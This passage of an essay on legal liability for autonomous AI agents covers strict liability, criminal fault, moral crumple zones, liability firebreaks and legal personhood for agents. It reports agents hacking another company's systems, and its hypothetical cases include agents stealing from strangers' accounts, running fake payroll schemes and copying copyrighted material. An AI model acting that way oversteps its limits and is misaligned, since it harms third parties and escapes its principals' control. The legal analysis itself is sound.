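Some people want to go further than product liability. In the summer of 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, recounts that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. Porcaro would apply an American rule for "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, which makes whoever carries out the activity pay for the damage, however careful they were.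 Porcaro argues that nobody can remove all of the risk advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. If that is true, negligence law is a poor fit, because it compensates victims only when somebody could reasonably have done more.

It is unclear whether American courts will agree. OpenAI is facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) warns that strict liability might not work, and that it might discourage open-source AI and push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

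### Punishing people without fault

Krook proposes strict liability in criminal law too. Users and the people agents hire would be liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for "systemic" risks, which threaten whole societies or their infrastructure. Users who knowingly get around a model's safety rules would commit a separate offence. Krook argues that strict liability makes people more vigilant and deters others. He compares developers to chemical manufacturers, who can be guilty of polluting a river without intending to.

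The obvious objection is that this would punish people who did nothing wrong. When a court convicts someone of theft, it publicly declares that person a thief, which is more serious than fining a factory for pollution. A court would make the woman who wanted a piano a scapegoat if it convicted her just to ensure that somebody was guilty. Limiting the offence to commonly known risks partly answers the objection, because someone who ignores such a risk is usually careless. In practice, prosecutors would not have to prove what the user was thinking, and most of those convicted would deserve some blame, though perhaps not much.

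Krook also borrows from the Animals Act 1971, an English law on damage by animals, and would treat the user as the agent's "keeper". As Krook presents the rule, keepers are strictly liable if they knew that the animal was dangerous. In fact, the Act requires such knowledge only for some animals. The keeper of a tiger is liable for injuries it causes whatever he knew, whereas the keeper of a dog is normally liable only if he knew of the characteristic that made it dangerous. If we treat agents like dogs, a user whose agent has never misbehaved will often escape liability, as Krook admits. If we treat them like tigers, even careful users are liable. This may be acceptable when the user only has to pay compensation, which is all the Animals Act requires, but sending a careful user to prison is much harder to justify.

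A fairer model is an offence of failing to prevent a crime, with a defence for those who took reasonable precautions. The UK already has one for large organisations whose employees or other associates commit fraud for their benefit. It would not help much with AI agents at present, because an associate has to be a person and someone has to commit the fraud. Parliament could extend it to fraudulent acts by software. A company that deployed an agent without safeguards would then be guilty of its own failure to prevent the agent's fraudulent acts.

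### When the nearest human takes the blame

A rule that names the wrong person can be worse than no rule. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it.

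In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers. People find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that nearly always works, so a company that relies on them to do this should expect lapses.

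Hired workers face this danger too. Under Krook's proposal, the woman an agent hired for fake payroll work might be guilty if it was common knowledge that agents run such schemes, even though she had less control over the theft than anyone else in the chain.

The British law on self-driving cars is a partial remedy because it protects the person in the driving seat. But the protection ends if the car signals that person to take over and they do not respond in time. How fair this is will depend on how much warning they get.

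A requirement for human approval can create the same problem with AI agents. Krook points out that people come to rely on the systems they supervise, and that reviewing every decision would make an agent very slow. If a user approves a theft out of habit, the deployer can produce a record of the user's agreement.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more selective approach called "liability firebreaks". At certain points in a long chain, an agent must either assume liability for what happens further down or go back to the human for authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible acts, such as making a financial trade, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. If the agent clearly asked the user in version 2 about taking money from strangers, the user would have to refuse or knowingly commit theft.

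An agent cannot assume liability in any useful sense because it has no legal identity and usually no money. A liability firebreak therefore works only if a company or an insurer has agreed beforehand to pay. Otherwise, the software records a promise that nobody has to keep. Such an agreement would also spare victims from having to work out which of several sub-agents had failed.

### Finding human fault in the software

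Another proposal keeps the existing liability rules and tries to improve the evidence. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts examine three features of an AI system as stand-ins for what they would look for in a person: how it pursues goals for intent, how it makes predictions for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of everyone who influenced the system to see whose choices led to the harm.

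One of Mukherjee and Chang's examples resembles version 2. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates several sub-agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, the user asked for nothing unlawful, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look past the agent's independence and examine the human decisions behind it.

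Safety design is the most useful of the three features. If the bank theft agent had no check on transfers from strangers' accounts, that would be good evidence that the developer or the deployer was careless. The agent's predictions could also help, for example if it had logged that strangers would lose money and the deployer had never read the logs. Goal-directedness is weaker evidence, because the agent's persistence in stealing would reveal little about whether the user wanted it to steal. If a court treated the software's goal as the user's intention, it would be making up the missing element of the crime.

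If the agent in the piano case turned out to have excellent safeguards, the same evidence would clear its developer. The method can therefore reveal fault that a company has hidden behind its software, but it gives no basis for blaming a company that was not at fault.

### Making the agent a defendant

If no human or company is a suitable defendant, the law could let victims sue the agent. Leibo and colleagues argue that legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI agent could have a duty to pay for harm without having a right to vote, and a society could impose that duty without first deciding whether the agent was conscious. The agent would need to be "addressable", meaning that others could identify it and hold it to its duties, perhaps through a public register.

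Leibo and colleagues compare this with the law of the sea. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can "arrest" the ship and have it sold to pay a claim. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or stop its software from running. They are mainly concerned with agents that have outlived their owners. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) also accepts that companies can pay for the acts of their own agents, but argues that this leaves out agents with no owner and proposes a credit system for AI.

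The comparison is imperfect because a ship is valuable and hard to hide, while an agent may have an empty account. Someone can also copy the agent's software before a court shuts it down. Krook describes a proposal that would address part of this problem by grouping a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation", tied to a human with a verified identity. A court could fine the group and, if necessary, bankrupt it.

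Companies could also use personhood to protect themselves. A developer could register an agent as a legal person, give it $100 and tell victims to sue the agent. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Roman law, which Mukherjee and Chang discuss, suggests a less drastic safeguard. An enslaved person had no legal personhood but could trade with a fund that the master provided. The master owed the full amount if he had ordered the transaction, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. On that model, the user in version 1 would owe everything the agent stole, and the user in version 2 would owe at most what was in the agent's fund. This would still be too generous to a careless user, so if an agent becomes a legal person, victims should be able to sue it in addition to anyone they could already sue.

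Sparrow's objection that a machine cannot suffer matters less when a rule is only meant to compensate people, because an insurance fund can pay a claim without suffering. Somebody has to provide the money for compensation before the agent starts work, in a form the agent cannot spend, such as a locked deposit or an insurance policy.
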